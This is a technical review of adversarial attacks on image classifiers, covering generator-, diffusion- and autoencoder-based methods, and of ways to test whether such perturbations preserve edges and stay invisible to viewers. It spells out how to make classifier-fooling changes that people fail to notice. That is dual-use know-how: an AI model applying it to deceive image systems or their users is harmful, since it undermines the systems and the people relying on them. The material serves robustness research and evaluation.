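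An attack that recolours each channel by a fixed rule changes every value of 0.6 in that channel in the same way, wherever it lies in the picture. It can't add grain to a uniform sky, whereas FilterFool's network can. The fixed rule also leaves far fewer ways to reach a wrong label, so an attacker may have to accept a stronger shift in colour.

How natural these images look depends first on the filter, because even a faithful imitation of an overdone filter looks overdone. At $\alpha=5$, linear enhancement makes fine detail six times as strong as in the original, which is more than most people would choose for an ordinary photograph. Stronger filters help the images fool other classifiers, so an attacker who needs transfer has a reason to accept a less natural picture.

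## Generators trained once and diffusion models

An attacker can train one network, a generator, on a large collection of pictures and then use it to compute a perturbation for any new picture in a single pass. FilterFool, by contrast, trains a new network for every picture. Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, are also trained in advance. Attacks that use them still optimise each picture separately, but they alter a compressed code of the picture instead of its pixels.

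### One generator for many pictures

A generator usually has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder shrinks the picture to a coarse grid in which each position summarises a large area. The decoder enlarges this grid to the original size and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. Some designs connect early encoder layers directly to late decoder layers, which helps the generator place changes exactly at edges.

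AdvGAN, published in 2018, trains the generator with a loss of three parts:

$$L_{\text{fool}}\big(x+G(x)\big)+\beta\max\big(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c\big)+\alpha\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)$$

$L_{\text{fool}}$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. The middle part penalises only perturbations larger than $c$. With $c=3$, a perturbation of size 2.5 adds nothing and one of size 4 adds $\beta$. In the last part, $D$ is a discriminator, a second network trained to output the probability that a picture is an original rather than an altered one. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the logarithm from −0.11 to −2.30, which rewards pictures that look real. If originals rarely have grain in the sky, the discriminator can learn to penalise it without an edge map.

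"Generative Adversarial Perturbations", which Poursaeed and colleagues published the same year, uses no discriminator and instead scales the generator's output to a fixed norm.

A current generator also does without a discriminator. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, attack pre-trained encoders, which developers download and combine with small classifiers of their own. The attacker has the encoder $E$ but not the classifier, so there are no logits to work with. Lei and colleagues choose one picture $x_t$ as the target and train the generator to minimise

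$$2\,\|E(x+G(x))-E(x_t)\|_2+\|G(x)\|_2$$

A classifier that receives nearly the same features for two pictures will usually give them the same label.

The tests used ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10. A generator also trained on CIFAR-10 produced the target label for almost 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but for only 61% of pictures in a collection of animal photographs. Training the generator on the animal photographs raised the 61% to 98%. A generator therefore works best on pictures that resemble its training set.

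Lei and colleagues also replaced the generator with a single perturbation for all pictures. Its success rate, averaged over seven encoders, ranged from 9% to 76% across three datasets, whereas the generator's stayed above 99.9%. Adapting the change to each picture therefore made the attack more successful, but this comparison didn't include an attack optimised separately for each picture.

When Lei and colleagues removed the size penalty, the altered pictures looked visibly different, even though the software still clipped the perturbation to a fixed limit. Neither part of their loss depends on where edges lie, so it doesn't penalize changes to a smooth area, such as a clear sky, more than changes of the same size along edges.

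### Cost and control compared with per-image attacks

A generator saves work only if it is used to attack enough pictures. Suppose training takes ten passes through 50,000 pictures, or 500,000 gradient steps. An attack that takes 200 steps per picture, as SSAH does on ImageNet, reaches the same total after 2,500 pictures. Ten-step projected gradient descent reaches it after 50,000. The generator also has to be retrained when the classifier, the target or the budget changes.

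A per-image attack can continue until the label changes and then shrink the perturbation. A generator makes one attempt per image, using a single set of weights trained on many images. The attacker can fix a failed attempt by using it as the starting point for a few ordinary gradient steps.

An attacker who uses a generator has to control structure through the generator's loss or its last layer. The last layer could multiply the output by a Sobel map, which guarantees small changes in smooth regions, or apply graph smoothing. A weighted penalty in the loss doesn't guarantee small changes in those regions for a new image. With a per-image attack, the attacker can check the finished image and continue if too much of the change is in a smooth region such as the sky.

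### Changing the code instead of the pixels

Several of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, which first compresses a picture with an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce their input. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as 150,528 numbers, becomes a latent code of 28 by 28 positions with four values each, or 3,136 numbers. Each position covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

The diffusion model works on this code. Its network $\epsilon$ predicts the noise in a noisy code $z_t$, and one denoising step computes

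$$z_{t-1}=a_t z_t+b_t\,\epsilon(z_t)$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers. To attack an existing picture, the software encodes it and runs some of these steps backwards, which adds noise in a way that the model can later remove. The attack alters the resulting code, denoises it, decodes it and runs the classifier on the picture. The gradient travels back through all these stages to the code.

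Reversing a step exactly would require $\epsilon(z_t)$ before $z_t$ is known. The usual method, DDIM inversion, uses $\epsilon(z_{t-1})$ instead. The small error in each step accumulates, so the restored picture can differ from the original even before any attack is made.

### DiffAttack and self-attention maps

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which they describe as the first attack to use diffusion models. DiffAttack divides denoising into 20 steps, runs the last five backwards, and adjusts the resulting latent code 30 times. This takes 150 denoising steps per picture, each with a forward and a backward pass through a network much larger than most classifiers. Chen and colleagues list the heavy computation as a limitation.

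DiffAttack holds the picture's structure in place through self-attention. At each position in the code, the diffusion model draws information from all positions, with weights that add up to 1. Positions that belong together usually give each other high weights. The self-attention map $S$ collects these weights, and the attack penalises its distance from the map of the unaltered code:

$$\|S-S_{\text{fixed}}\|_2^2$$

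This example uses three positions, two in the sky and one on a wall. The maps below show the original weights and the weights after the second position has come to look like wall.

$$S_{\text{fixed}}=\begin{bmatrix}0.45&0.45&0.10\\0.45&0.45&0.10\\0.10&0.10&0.80\end{bmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{bmatrix}0.80&0.10&0.10\\0.10&0.45&0.45\\0.10&0.45&0.45\end{bmatrix}$$

Six weights have changed by 0.35, so the penalty is $6\times0.35^2=0.735$. A slight change of colour across the whole sky could leave the weights almost unchanged, and the penalty would then be close to zero. The map therefore protects the layout of regions more than their exact appearance. It also gives little protection to details smaller than 8 by 8 pixels, because it has at most one position for each block of that size.

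Chen and colleagues added their safeguards one at a time in attacks on Inception v3. They measured FID against ImageNet's validation images, and the unaltered test images score 57.8 by this measure.

| Steps run backwards | Self-attention penalty | Improved reconstruction | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No | 97.9 |
| 5 | No | No | 66.7 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 63.5 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 62.3 |

Most of the improvement in FID came from running fewer steps backwards, and the self-attention penalty accounts for only 3.2 points. However, FID may not reflect a shifted outline in an individual picture, even if the penalty would have prevented it.

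Another part of DiffAttack's loss is meant to improve transfer to other classifiers. A cross-attention map shows how strongly each position in the picture responds to the caption, such as "beagle". DiffAttack lowers the map's variance, which spreads the response more evenly over the picture instead of concentrating it on the dog. This part of the loss lowered the other classifiers' average accuracy only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.4%.

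Against ResNet-50, DiffAttack cut accuracy from 92.7% to 3.7%, with an FID of 62.6. PerC-AL, the per-image attack on colour distance, cut accuracy to 6.5% with an FID of 58.2, almost the same as that of the unaltered pictures. The diffusion model mainly helped with transfer. DiffAttack's pictures lowered the average accuracy of ten other classifiers to 39.2%, while PerC-AL's lowered it only to 86.8%. Someone who has full access to the classifier and wants the smallest visible change has little reason to use DiffAttack.

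### Why IDATA changes low frequencies

*IDATA* (August 2026) changes only the coarse Haar part of the latent code, after 20 of 50 noise steps.

Coarse changes, which SSAH avoids in pixels, have a different effect in a latent code. Adding 10 levels to a block of sky pixels leaves a pale patch, but after a change to the latent code, the remaining denoising steps and the decoder fill in edges and texture to fit the altered code. The detail parts of a noisy code are also a poor place for an attack, because noise is spread evenly over the wavelet parts while most of a picture's variation is coarse. Suppose the coarse part of a clean code has a variance of 3.4 and each detail part 0.2. After these variances are halved and noise with a variance of 0.5 is added to every part, the picture accounts for 77% of the variance in the coarse part but only 17% in each detail part. Changes to the detail parts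 then mostly alter noise, which the model may turn into false texture. In comparisons shown in *IDATA*, changing the high frequencies produced fine, grainy artefacts, while changing the low ones produced smoother patterns that followed the objects.

The coarse content survives because the change is small. The attack makes 20 updates of 0.01, so if it starts from zero, no coarse value can change by more than 0.2. The inverse Haar transform halves this limit to 0.1 for each latent value, which is small because Stable Diffusion scales its latents so that typical values are around 1. A penalty on LPIPS also keeps the decoded picture close to the original. A much larger change to the same low frequencies could move or reshape objects.

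*IDATA* also removes the error in running steps backwards. It processes two copies of the code, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and computes

$$u^x=a_t z^x_t+b_t\,\epsilon(z^y_t),\qquad u^y=a_t z^y_t+b_t\,\epsilon(u^x)$$

Given $u^x$ and $u^y$, the software can compute $\epsilon(u^x)$, use it to recover $z^y_t$ exactly, and then use $z^y_t$ to recover $z^x_t$. A further step mixes the copies and is also exactly reversible, so instead of storing all the intermediate codes, the software can recompute them when it needs their gradients.

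| Low frequencies only | Reversible steps | Average success on other classifiers | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| Yes | No | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| No | Yes | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

The benefit of the low-frequency limit in this test was a lower LPIPS. The limit reduced success by more than two points, although *IDATA* presents it as a way to improve transfer.

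The full attack has only a small lead over DiffAttack. Its pictures, made to fool ResNet-50, fooled other classifiers 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack. Its LPIPS was 0.133, compared with 0.137. *IDATA* minimises LPIPS directly, so a slightly better score is weak evidence that its pictures look closer to the originals.

### Adding an object to absorb the change

A stronger attack through a diffusion model can distort the main object. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026), Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues place a second object, which they call a carrier, in the background. The attack still changes the whole picture, but part of the change falls on the carrier.

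This works because the attack rescales the gradient to a fixed overall size at each step. If $g_S$, $g_C$ and $g_R$ are the parts of the gradient on the subject, the carrier and the rest of the picture, the change to the subject is proportional to

$$\frac{\|g_S\|_2}{\sqrt{\|g_S\|_2^2+\|g_C\|_2^2+\|g_R\|_2^2}}$$

With $\|g_S\|_2=3$, $\|g_R\|_2=1$ and no carrier, this is 0.95. A carrier with $\|g_C\|_2=4$ lowers it to 0.59. The calculation assumes that the carrier leaves the other two parts of the gradient unchanged, which may not hold in a real picture.

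Jiang and colleagues built three versions with FLUX, a newer image generator. The composite version pastes the subject onto a new background that contains the carrier, then attacks the result. Clean inpainting uses FLUX to redraw the background around the subject before the attack, and joint inpainting combines the redrawing with the attack. All three guide only the last 15 of 50 steps towards the target label.

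The table covers 600 pairs of a subject and a target label. Appearance measures how similar the subject's features, computed by a network called DINOv3, are before and after the attack. Outline measures the overlap between the subject's area before and after the attack. Both equal 1 when there is no change.

| Version | Carrier | Success on ResNet-50 | Target in other classifiers' top five | Appearance | Outline |
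|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | None | 93.3% | 2.2% | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| Composite | Another class | 96.5% | 7.2% | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| Composite | Target class | 98.0% | 34.2% | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| Clean inpainting | Another class | 95.0% | 3.0% | 0.980 | 0.992 |
| Clean inpainting | Target class | 99.7% | 52.1% | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| Joint inpainting | Another class | 29.7% | 5.1% | 0.996 | 0.993 |
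| Joint inpainting | Target class | 74.2% | 55.1% | 0.996 | 0.993 |

At this strength, the carrier protects the subject's appearance but adds no protection to its outline, which was already almost unchanged. Joint inpainting keeps the appearance best because it restores the subject's part of the code from the original after every step. Restoring that part also limits the attack, especially when the carrier doesn't belong to the target class.

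The advantage is larger in stronger attacks. With guidance at ten times the normal strength, every version tested succeeded on ResNet-50 every time. The appearance score fell to 0.793 without a carrier and to 0.935 for the composite version with a target-class carrier. Clean inpainting scored 0.981, but this matches its score at normal strength to four decimal places, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

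The high transfer rates require a carrier of the target class. If the target is "school bus", the background contains a school bus, so a classifier that predicts "school bus" is correctly identifying something in the picture. Even before the attack, other classifiers had the target in their top five for 36% of such pictures. The attack adds to this. When Jiang and colleagues excluded pictures where the target was already in the top five, the transfer rate for clean inpainting, averaged over both kinds of carrier, fell only from 27.6% to 23.2%.

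In 5,398 of 5,400 pictures, at least two of three viewers still chose the intended subject as the main one, from four labels that included the target. They weren't asked whether the picture looked altered. The preservation scores also use as their baseline a picture that already contains the carrier, so they don't count the replaced background. The method suits someone who generates test pictures, but not someone who has to keep a particular photograph intact.

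### An attack that needs only the label

The attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (May 2026) also changes a latent code, but it uses an ordinary autoencoder based on VGG16 instead of a diffusion model. It needs only the label that the target classifier gives each submitted picture, not the classifier's scores or gradients.

Autoencoders blur pictures, so the attack never uses the decoded picture directly. With $G$ as the decoder, $z_s$ as the code of the original $x_0$ and $z$ as the altered code, the result is

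$$x'=x_0+G(z)-G(z_s)$$

Suppose an original pixel has the value 120, the unaltered code decodes to 112, and the altered code decodes to 115. Using 115 directly would darken the pixel by 5 levels, mostly because of the autoencoder's error. The formula instead adds the difference between the two decoded values, 3, to the original pixel and gives 123. When the researchers used the decoded picture directly, the results were visibly blurred and had distorted colours.

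The search starts from a code $z_b$ on the boundary between a right and a wrong label. The attack submits pictures with small random changes to this code and averages the changes, counting those that cause an error as positive and the others as negative. The average estimates which way the boundary faces. The attack then looks for a new boundary point along a semicircle whose diameter runs from $z_b$ to the original code $z_s$. No point on this semicircle is farther from $z_s$ than $z_b$ is, and a point 60 degrees off the direct line from $z_s$ to $z_b$ is half as far. The number of random changes grows as $30\sqrt t$ in round $t$, so 10,000 queries allow about 60 rounds.

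Against a vision transformer, the untargeted latent-chord attack reached an average SSIM of 0.996 after 10,000 queries. CGBA, a similar search that works on pixels, reached 0.993 with a smaller average L2 size, 1.7 against 3.1. The gap in SSIM was much larger after 1,000 queries, with 0.956 for the latent-chord attack and 0.827 for CGBA. Targeted attacks are harder, and the targeted latent-chord attack reached an SSIM of 0.988 on the same model after 10,000 queries.

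The paper also attributes the attack's efficiency to a larger search space, with up to twice as many dimensions as the latent code. That bound applies to differences between any two decoded pictures. For a given original, $G(z_s)$ is fixed and only $z$ can vary, so the search space has no more dimensions than the code. The cancelled reconstruction error better explains the picture quality.

### Faults in decoded pictures

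When a decoder produces the final picture, it damages texture more often than anything else. The model can replace the original grain of fur or stone with a plausible substitute, or make it too crisp. *IDATA* shows a steamed bun that looks unnaturally sharp after attacks by DiffAttack and other diffusion methods. A decoded picture may also look natural on its own but still differ clearly from the original.

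Small details can also change. Lettering, a distant face or the spokes of a wheel may occupy only a few positions in the latent code, and a slight change there can alter a letter or move a spoke. Such an error barely affects an average over the whole picture, so a tester should compare these areas at full size.

Some of the damage may come from the autoencoder or the inversion. A tester can measure it by running each picture through the same stages without an attack, then comparing the original, this reconstruction and the adversarial image. The tester should also run the classifier on the reconstruction, because a misclassification there doesn't count as a success for the attack. The subtraction in the latent-chord attack could remove some of this damage from diffusion attacks too, but only where the model makes the same error with and without the attack.

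## Checking that edges are intact and that people cannot see the change

A tester has to check edges and visibility separately, because a change can be visible while leaving every outline in place, or disturb an edge map without being visible. Edge maps, magnification and image scores can rule out a poor attack early with little effort, but only a study with viewers can show that people don't notice the change.

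### Comparing edge maps

A tester runs the same edge detector on the original and the altered picture and counts the edge pixels that match, usually allowing a shift of a pixel or so. Suppose the original has 1,000 edge pixels, the altered picture has 1,200, and 900 match. This means 90% of the original edge pixels survived, and 75% of those in the altered picture were in the original. The F-score combines these shares, here giving 0.82, but it's better to report them separately because missing edges suggest blurred or shifted outlines, while new edges often come from grain in a smooth area.

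The result depends on the detector. The Canny detector, a common choice, blurs the picture first and drops weak edges, so it reacts to outlines and largely ignores faint grain. Edge-SSIM, which Heng and colleagues used for their harmonic attack, is much more sensitive to grain. It applies SSIM to the Laplacian maps of the two pictures instead of the pictures themselves. The Laplacian at a pixel is the sum of its four neighbours minus four times the pixel:

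$$x_{i-1,j}+x_{i+1,j}+x_{i,j-1}+x_{i,j+1}-4x_{i,j}$$

Suppose a sky at level 200 meets a wall at level 80. In the edge map, the sky pixels along the boundary have a value of −120, the wall pixels beside them have 120, and the pixels inside an even sky have 0. If an attack adds a checkerboard of plus and minus 4 levels, the pixels inside the sky change from 0 to plus or minus 32, which is over a quarter of the magnitude at the boundary. Edge-SSIM therefore falls close to zero in the sky, although the wall hasn't moved.

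A low edge-SSIM score shows that fine detail has changed, but not whether the outlines have. The score also falls when a filter strengthens existing detail. For example, making all detail 3.7 times as strong halves SSIM's contrast factor, even though every edge stays in place.

Learned edge detectors are less reliable for this check, because an attack can fool them too. In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) attacked HED, the network that Kuriabov and colleagues used to find edges. The table gives results for 200 photographs with an attack budget of 16 levels. The F-score here measures how well HED's edges match hand-drawn outlines.

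| Aim of the attack | HED's F-score | SSIM | Edge-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Any error | 0.545 | 0.760 | 0.342 |
| Swap edges and non-edges | 0.312 | 0.684 | 0.281 |
| Remove edges | 0.573 | 0.754 | 0.318 |
| Add edges everywhere | 0.580 | 0.675 | 0.297 |

The swapping attack had already cut the F-score to 0.445 at a budget of 4 levels. Strong edges mostly survived these attacks, but HED was easier to fool about edges that need more context to detect, such as the line between a mountain and the sky.

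HED and a fixed filter can give opposite results, as they did for the attack that removed edges. The HED network gave the edges lower probabilities, but the average size of the Laplacian, which measures fine variation, rose from 37 to 51, more than in any other attack.

The same perturbations also fooled image classifiers, especially VGG16, which shares its architecture with HED. Conversely, an attack on a classifier may disturb HED, so a changed HED map doesn't prove that the outlines have changed. Testers should rely on a fixed filter and look at the picture wherever HED and the filter disagree.

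### Magnifying a single picture

Testers often display the perturbation itself, scaled up to full contrast. This shows where the change falls but not whether people would notice it, since anyone can see a change once software has isolated and amplified it. Zhang and colleagues propose a harder test that needs only the altered picture. They magnify its local contrast:

$$\mathrm{mag}(x)=\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma(x)+(1-\beta)\,\sigma_\Omega}$$

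Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the local mean and standard deviation at each pixel, and $\sigma_\Omega$ is the standard deviation of the whole picture. The number $\beta$, which they set to 0.8, controls how much the formula strengthens areas with little variation.

The local mean comes from a bilateral filter, which gives more weight to pixels that are nearby and similar in brightness. This keeps a wall from affecting the mean of the sky beside it. Both weights have a standard deviation of 5, presumably in pixels for distance and in levels for brightness. $\sigma(x)$ is the square root of the average squared deviation from that mean, using the same weights. The paper prints an exponent of −1/2 here, which must be a misprint for 1/2, because dividing by the result would weaken the flat areas that the formula should magnify.

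Suppose the whole picture has a standard deviation of 50 levels. A sky pixel that lies 1 level from its local mean, with a local standard deviation of 1, becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.8\times1+0.2\times50}\approx0.09$$

A leaf pixel whose two values are both 4 levels becomes 0.30. If an attack raises the sky's two values to 3 levels, the sky pixel becomes 0.24, and the grain looks almost as strong as the detail in the leaves. At $\beta=1$, all three pixels would become 1, and the tester couldn't tell weak grain from strong.

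Zhang and colleagues show a photograph in which magnification reveals the patterns of several common attacks. One is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a classifier on many pictures, and its known shape is recognisable. When magnified, the picture from their own smooth attack looks like the original.

But the test favours smooth attacks. A perturbation that is nearly equal at similar neighbouring pixels shifts each pixel and its local mean by about the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it. Magnification can therefore reveal a checkerboard pattern in the sky but not a tint, a pale patch or a filter's change in brightness. It also amplifies the sensor noise and compression blocks in ordinary photographs, so a fair test mixes magnified originals with magnified adversarial images and asks someone who doesn't know which is which to sort them.

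### What image scores miss

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, expresses the mean squared change (MSE) in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and changing every pixel value by 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB. For pictures of a given size, PSNR depends only on the L2 norm of the change, so it also does not measure where the change falls.

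SSIM reacts to grain in a flat area, but raising a grey region from level 128 to 138 lowers its score only to 0.997. Software that converts pictures to greyscale before computing SSIM also misses colour changes that leave the grey level unchanged. Averaging the score over the whole picture can hide local damage. If SSIM drops to 0.3 in 1% of a picture and stays at 1 elsewhere, the average is still 0.993.

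LPIPS compares images using the features of a trained network, so it can detect changes in texture that PSNR treats the same as any other pixel change. But this network resembles the classifiers under attack, so LPIPS may overstate how visible a perturbation is to people.

*VeilLens* compares four methods on 100 street photographs, and the results illustrate several of these problems. MM-PGD and GeoShield, two attacks that hide where a photograph was taken, both had a budget of 8/255. Of the other two methods, one blurs any text and the other has the image generator GPT-Image-2 redraw the picture. MUSIQ, a no-reference score, rates a picture without comparing it with an original.

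| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | MUSIQ | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 37.9 | – |
| MM-PGD | 45.5 | 0.989 | 0.035 | 37.8 | 61.3% |
| GeoShield | 34.2 | 0.852 | 0.273 | 30.9 | 99.3% |
| Text blurring | 47.7 | 0.997 | 0.006 | 37.9 | 0.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 27.4 | 0.861 | 0.140 | 47.0 | 99.8% |

GeoShield's LPIPS is 7.7 times that of MM-PGD under the same budget. *VeilLens* attributes this to the share of pixels each attack changes, but GeoShield's share is only 1.6 times as large. The PSNR figures suggest it matters more that GeoShield comes much closer to the limit at most pixels. They correspond to a typical change of about 5.0 levels at each pixel GeoShield alters, compared with 1.7 levels for MM-PGD. No viewers compared the two attacks, so GeoShield's changes are not necessarily 7.7 times as visible.

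Text blurring has the best PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores because it changes so few pixels. But those pixels make up the lettering on signs, so anyone who tries to read a sign will notice the blur.

MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, two no-reference scores, estimate how good a picture looks, not whether anyone altered it. The redrawn pictures get much higher MUSIQ scores than the originals, although almost every pixel has changed. Damage can even raise the CLIP-IQA score, which went from 0.19 to 0.31 on 500 street photographs after software replaced a random 10% of the pixels with blurred values.

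*SCOOTER* compared image scores with people's ratings of the same pictures. Of the 15 scores that use the original image, TOPIQ matched the ratings most consistently, but its rank correlation with them rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks.

Scores for whole sets of pictures did worse. A Fréchet distance, the kind of measure behind FID, ranked the recolouring attack NCF as closest to real photographs, although viewers found its changes the most obvious. Set size may explain part of this, because Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small sets. NCF had about 2,700 successful pictures, while the attack that viewers found most convincing had about 240.

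*SCOOTER* also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 multimodal model, as a cheap first check. The model gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the pictures from four attacks, but to only 61% and 29% of those from the other two, which people on average did recognise as modified. Rating nearly 3,000 pictures cost about $5, against roughly £215 for a study with people. Newer models may do better, but testers would still have to check them against human ratings.

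### What viewers noticed

An edge-preserving attack should at least be harder to see than an ordinary one with the same budget. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice ordinary perturbations. They had 330 people each judge whether 50 pictures of birds were perturbed. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with adversarial perturbations at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

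People spotted more than 80% of the adversarial images at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but missed nearly all at the smallest budget. The usual budget of 8/255 therefore doesn't guarantee that changes are invisible to people.

Some features of the study probably made detection easier. Participants saw several versions of the same photograph, so they could compare them from memory, and the instructions included an example at 8/255. Four fifths of the pictures were adversarial, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time. The low detection rate at the smallest budget shows that most people didn't answer this way.

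In the FilterFool study, Shamsabadi and colleagues showed 33 people an adversarial image and an ordinary filtered image, together with the original, and asked, "Are there any differences between these two filtered images?" Each pair stayed on screen for 7 seconds. The study used 15 images for each of four filters, five each from the low, middle and high SSIM groups.

In 83% of answers, people saw no difference between FilterFool's images and ordinary filtered ones. This supports the claim that FilterFool imitates filters closely, but participants were not asked about differences from the original. One of the filters darkens mid-grey to half its level, which viewers would almost certainly notice beside the original. Shamsabadi and colleagues also mention no control pairs with a known difference. Without such pairs, a careless participant who always answers "no" makes the attack look better.

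*SCOOTER* showed people one picture at a time, without the original. It tested three recolouring attacks and three diffusion attacks with 346 people, using a separate group for each attack. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Each person then rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"). Six further pictures served as attention checks.

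| Attack | Type | People | Success on the classifier | Adversarial images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 74 | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 61 | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

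None of the attacks came close to matching real photographs. AdvPP did best, but it fooled the classifier on only 8% of photographs, and those may have needed unusually small changes. A fair ranking would compare attacks at the same success rate.

The ratings of real photographs also varied, and were lowest in the AdvPP and ACA groups, where people took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in other groups. Viewers apparently become more suspicious of real pictures when altered ones are harder to spot. A rating for adversarial images therefore means little unless the same people also rate real photographs in the same session.

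*SCOOTER* used a classifier adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255. This may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary classifier would require, which the researchers suggest is one reason the pictures looked worse than the examples in the original papers. They also found almost no correlation between how real the pictures looked and how widely they fooled four ordinary classifiers, and they take this as a sign that the result isn't specific to their classifier. But the attacks made those pictures to fool the adversarially trained classifier, so the correlation can't show how large a change an ordinary one would need.

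None of the six attacks limits its changes to edges, texture or fine detail. DiffAttack comes closest to preserving structure, through its penalty on self-attention maps, but its images often had unnaturally smooth textures or damaged lettering. The study can't show whether people would notice a well-made edge-preserving perturbation.

### Equivalence testing

A small study can easily miss a real difference between ratings of original and altered pictures. Researchers sometimes find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that people can't see the change.

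Suppose ten people rate real photographs 0.4 points higher than adversarial images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in this gap across people. A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.15, which is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.97, so the true gap could be almost a full point. If a non-significant result counted as evidence that people cannot see the change, researchers could get that evidence more easily by testing fewer people.

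An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is too large to ignore. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable gap in advance, which is 0.2 points in *SCOOTER*, then runs one test to rule out a gap below −0.2 and another to rule out a gap above 0.2. The pictures count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

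In the example with ten people, that interval runs from −0.06 to 0.86, so the attack fails. With 100 people and an average gap of 0.05, it would run from about −0.08 to 0.18, and the attack would pass. A very large study can find a gap that is statistically significant but small enough to pass. With 1,000 people and a gap of 0.08, for example, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.12.

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that people can see the change, since the study may have been too small. In *SCOOTER*, however, the p-value for ruling out a gap above 0.2 was 1.000 for all six attacks. The observed gaps were so far above 0.2 that the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have been highly significant.

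The researchers based the 0.2 limit on how much the average rating of real photographs varied when they repeatedly drew smaller groups from their first three studies, so it doesn't mark the point at which a change becomes visible. An average can also hide obvious failures. If 8% of an attack's pictures are rated −1.5 and the rest 0.9, the same as real photographs, the attack's average is only 0.19 below that of real photographs, even though that 8% is plainly altered.

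### A study for an edge-preserving attack

A test of whether people can see the change should show them the original. Each trial can show the original at the top and, below it, an identical copy and the adversarial version in random order. Viewers must pick the lower picture that differs from the original, so someone who sees no difference is right half the time. Asking which picture they prefer would not test this. In *VeilLens*, people chose the protected picture in 71% of answers, which measures how acceptable the edits were, not whether anyone noticed them.

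Ten seconds per trial is a reasonable limit, slightly longer than in the FilterFool study and close to the average time per picture in *SCOOTER*. To support a claim that people miss the change even on close inspection, the study also needs a version without a time limit. The pictures should be in a lossless format, with each image pixel covering a whole number of screen pixels, because compression or rescaling could remove the detail being tested.

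A suitable set would contain 240 photographs, half of them with large smooth areas such as sky or plain walls. Each photograph needs two adversarial versions, one from the edge-preserving attack and one from the same attack without the edge rule, with both attacks tuned to the same success rate. Comparing the two versions shows whether the rule makes the change harder to see. Each person should see each photograph only once, so that they cannot compare versions from memory, as was possible in the bird study.

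The number of people depends on the largest acceptable rate of correct answers. If viewers see the change in a share $d$ of trials and guess in the rest, they are right in $0.5+d/2$ of them. A limit of 55% therefore allows them to see the change in 10% of trials. If viewers really are guessing, a study needs about

$$\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx857$$

independent answers for a 90% chance of showing that the rate is below 55%. The first two numbers come from the 5% test level and the 90% chance of success, and 0.25 is the variance of a guess.

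Answers from the same person or about the same photograph are not fully independent, so the study should collect more answers than it would need if they were. Sixty people who each judge 40 pictures from each attack would give 2,400 answers per attack. Only 58% of the people *SCOOTER* invited were included in its results, so the researcher should invite about 105 people to get 60. The researcher can use six extra trials with strong, obvious noise to identify people who aren't paying attention. The whole session would take about 18 minutes.

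The analysis should allow for differences between people and between photographs, as *SCOOTER* does with a mixed-effects model. The attack passes if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the share of correct answers is below 55%. The researcher should repeat this test on the half of the photographs with large smooth areas, where an edge-preserving attack is supposed to help most. This half provides only 1,200 answers, so the test can tolerate less correlation between them.

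Individual images need checking too. Each adversarial image gets ten answers, and guessing produces nine or more correct answers about 1% of the time. Among 240 images, two or three should reach that level by chance. If 20 do, people can see the change in some images even if the average score passes.

If an attack imitates a photo filter, viewers would notice the filter's effect at once beside the original, so they should instead rate single pictures on *SCOOTER*'s scale. The comparison pictures should be ordinary filtered photographs rather than untouched ones, and viewers should judge whether anyone has altered each picture beyond applying a normal filter. With a limit of 0.2 points and a true gap of zero, the study needs about 68 people for a 90% chance of passing if the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, and about 170 if it is 0.8. *SCOOTER*'s group size of 50 would be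 enough only if the standard deviation were below about 0.43, so the researcher should measure it in a small pilot study before choosing the sample size.

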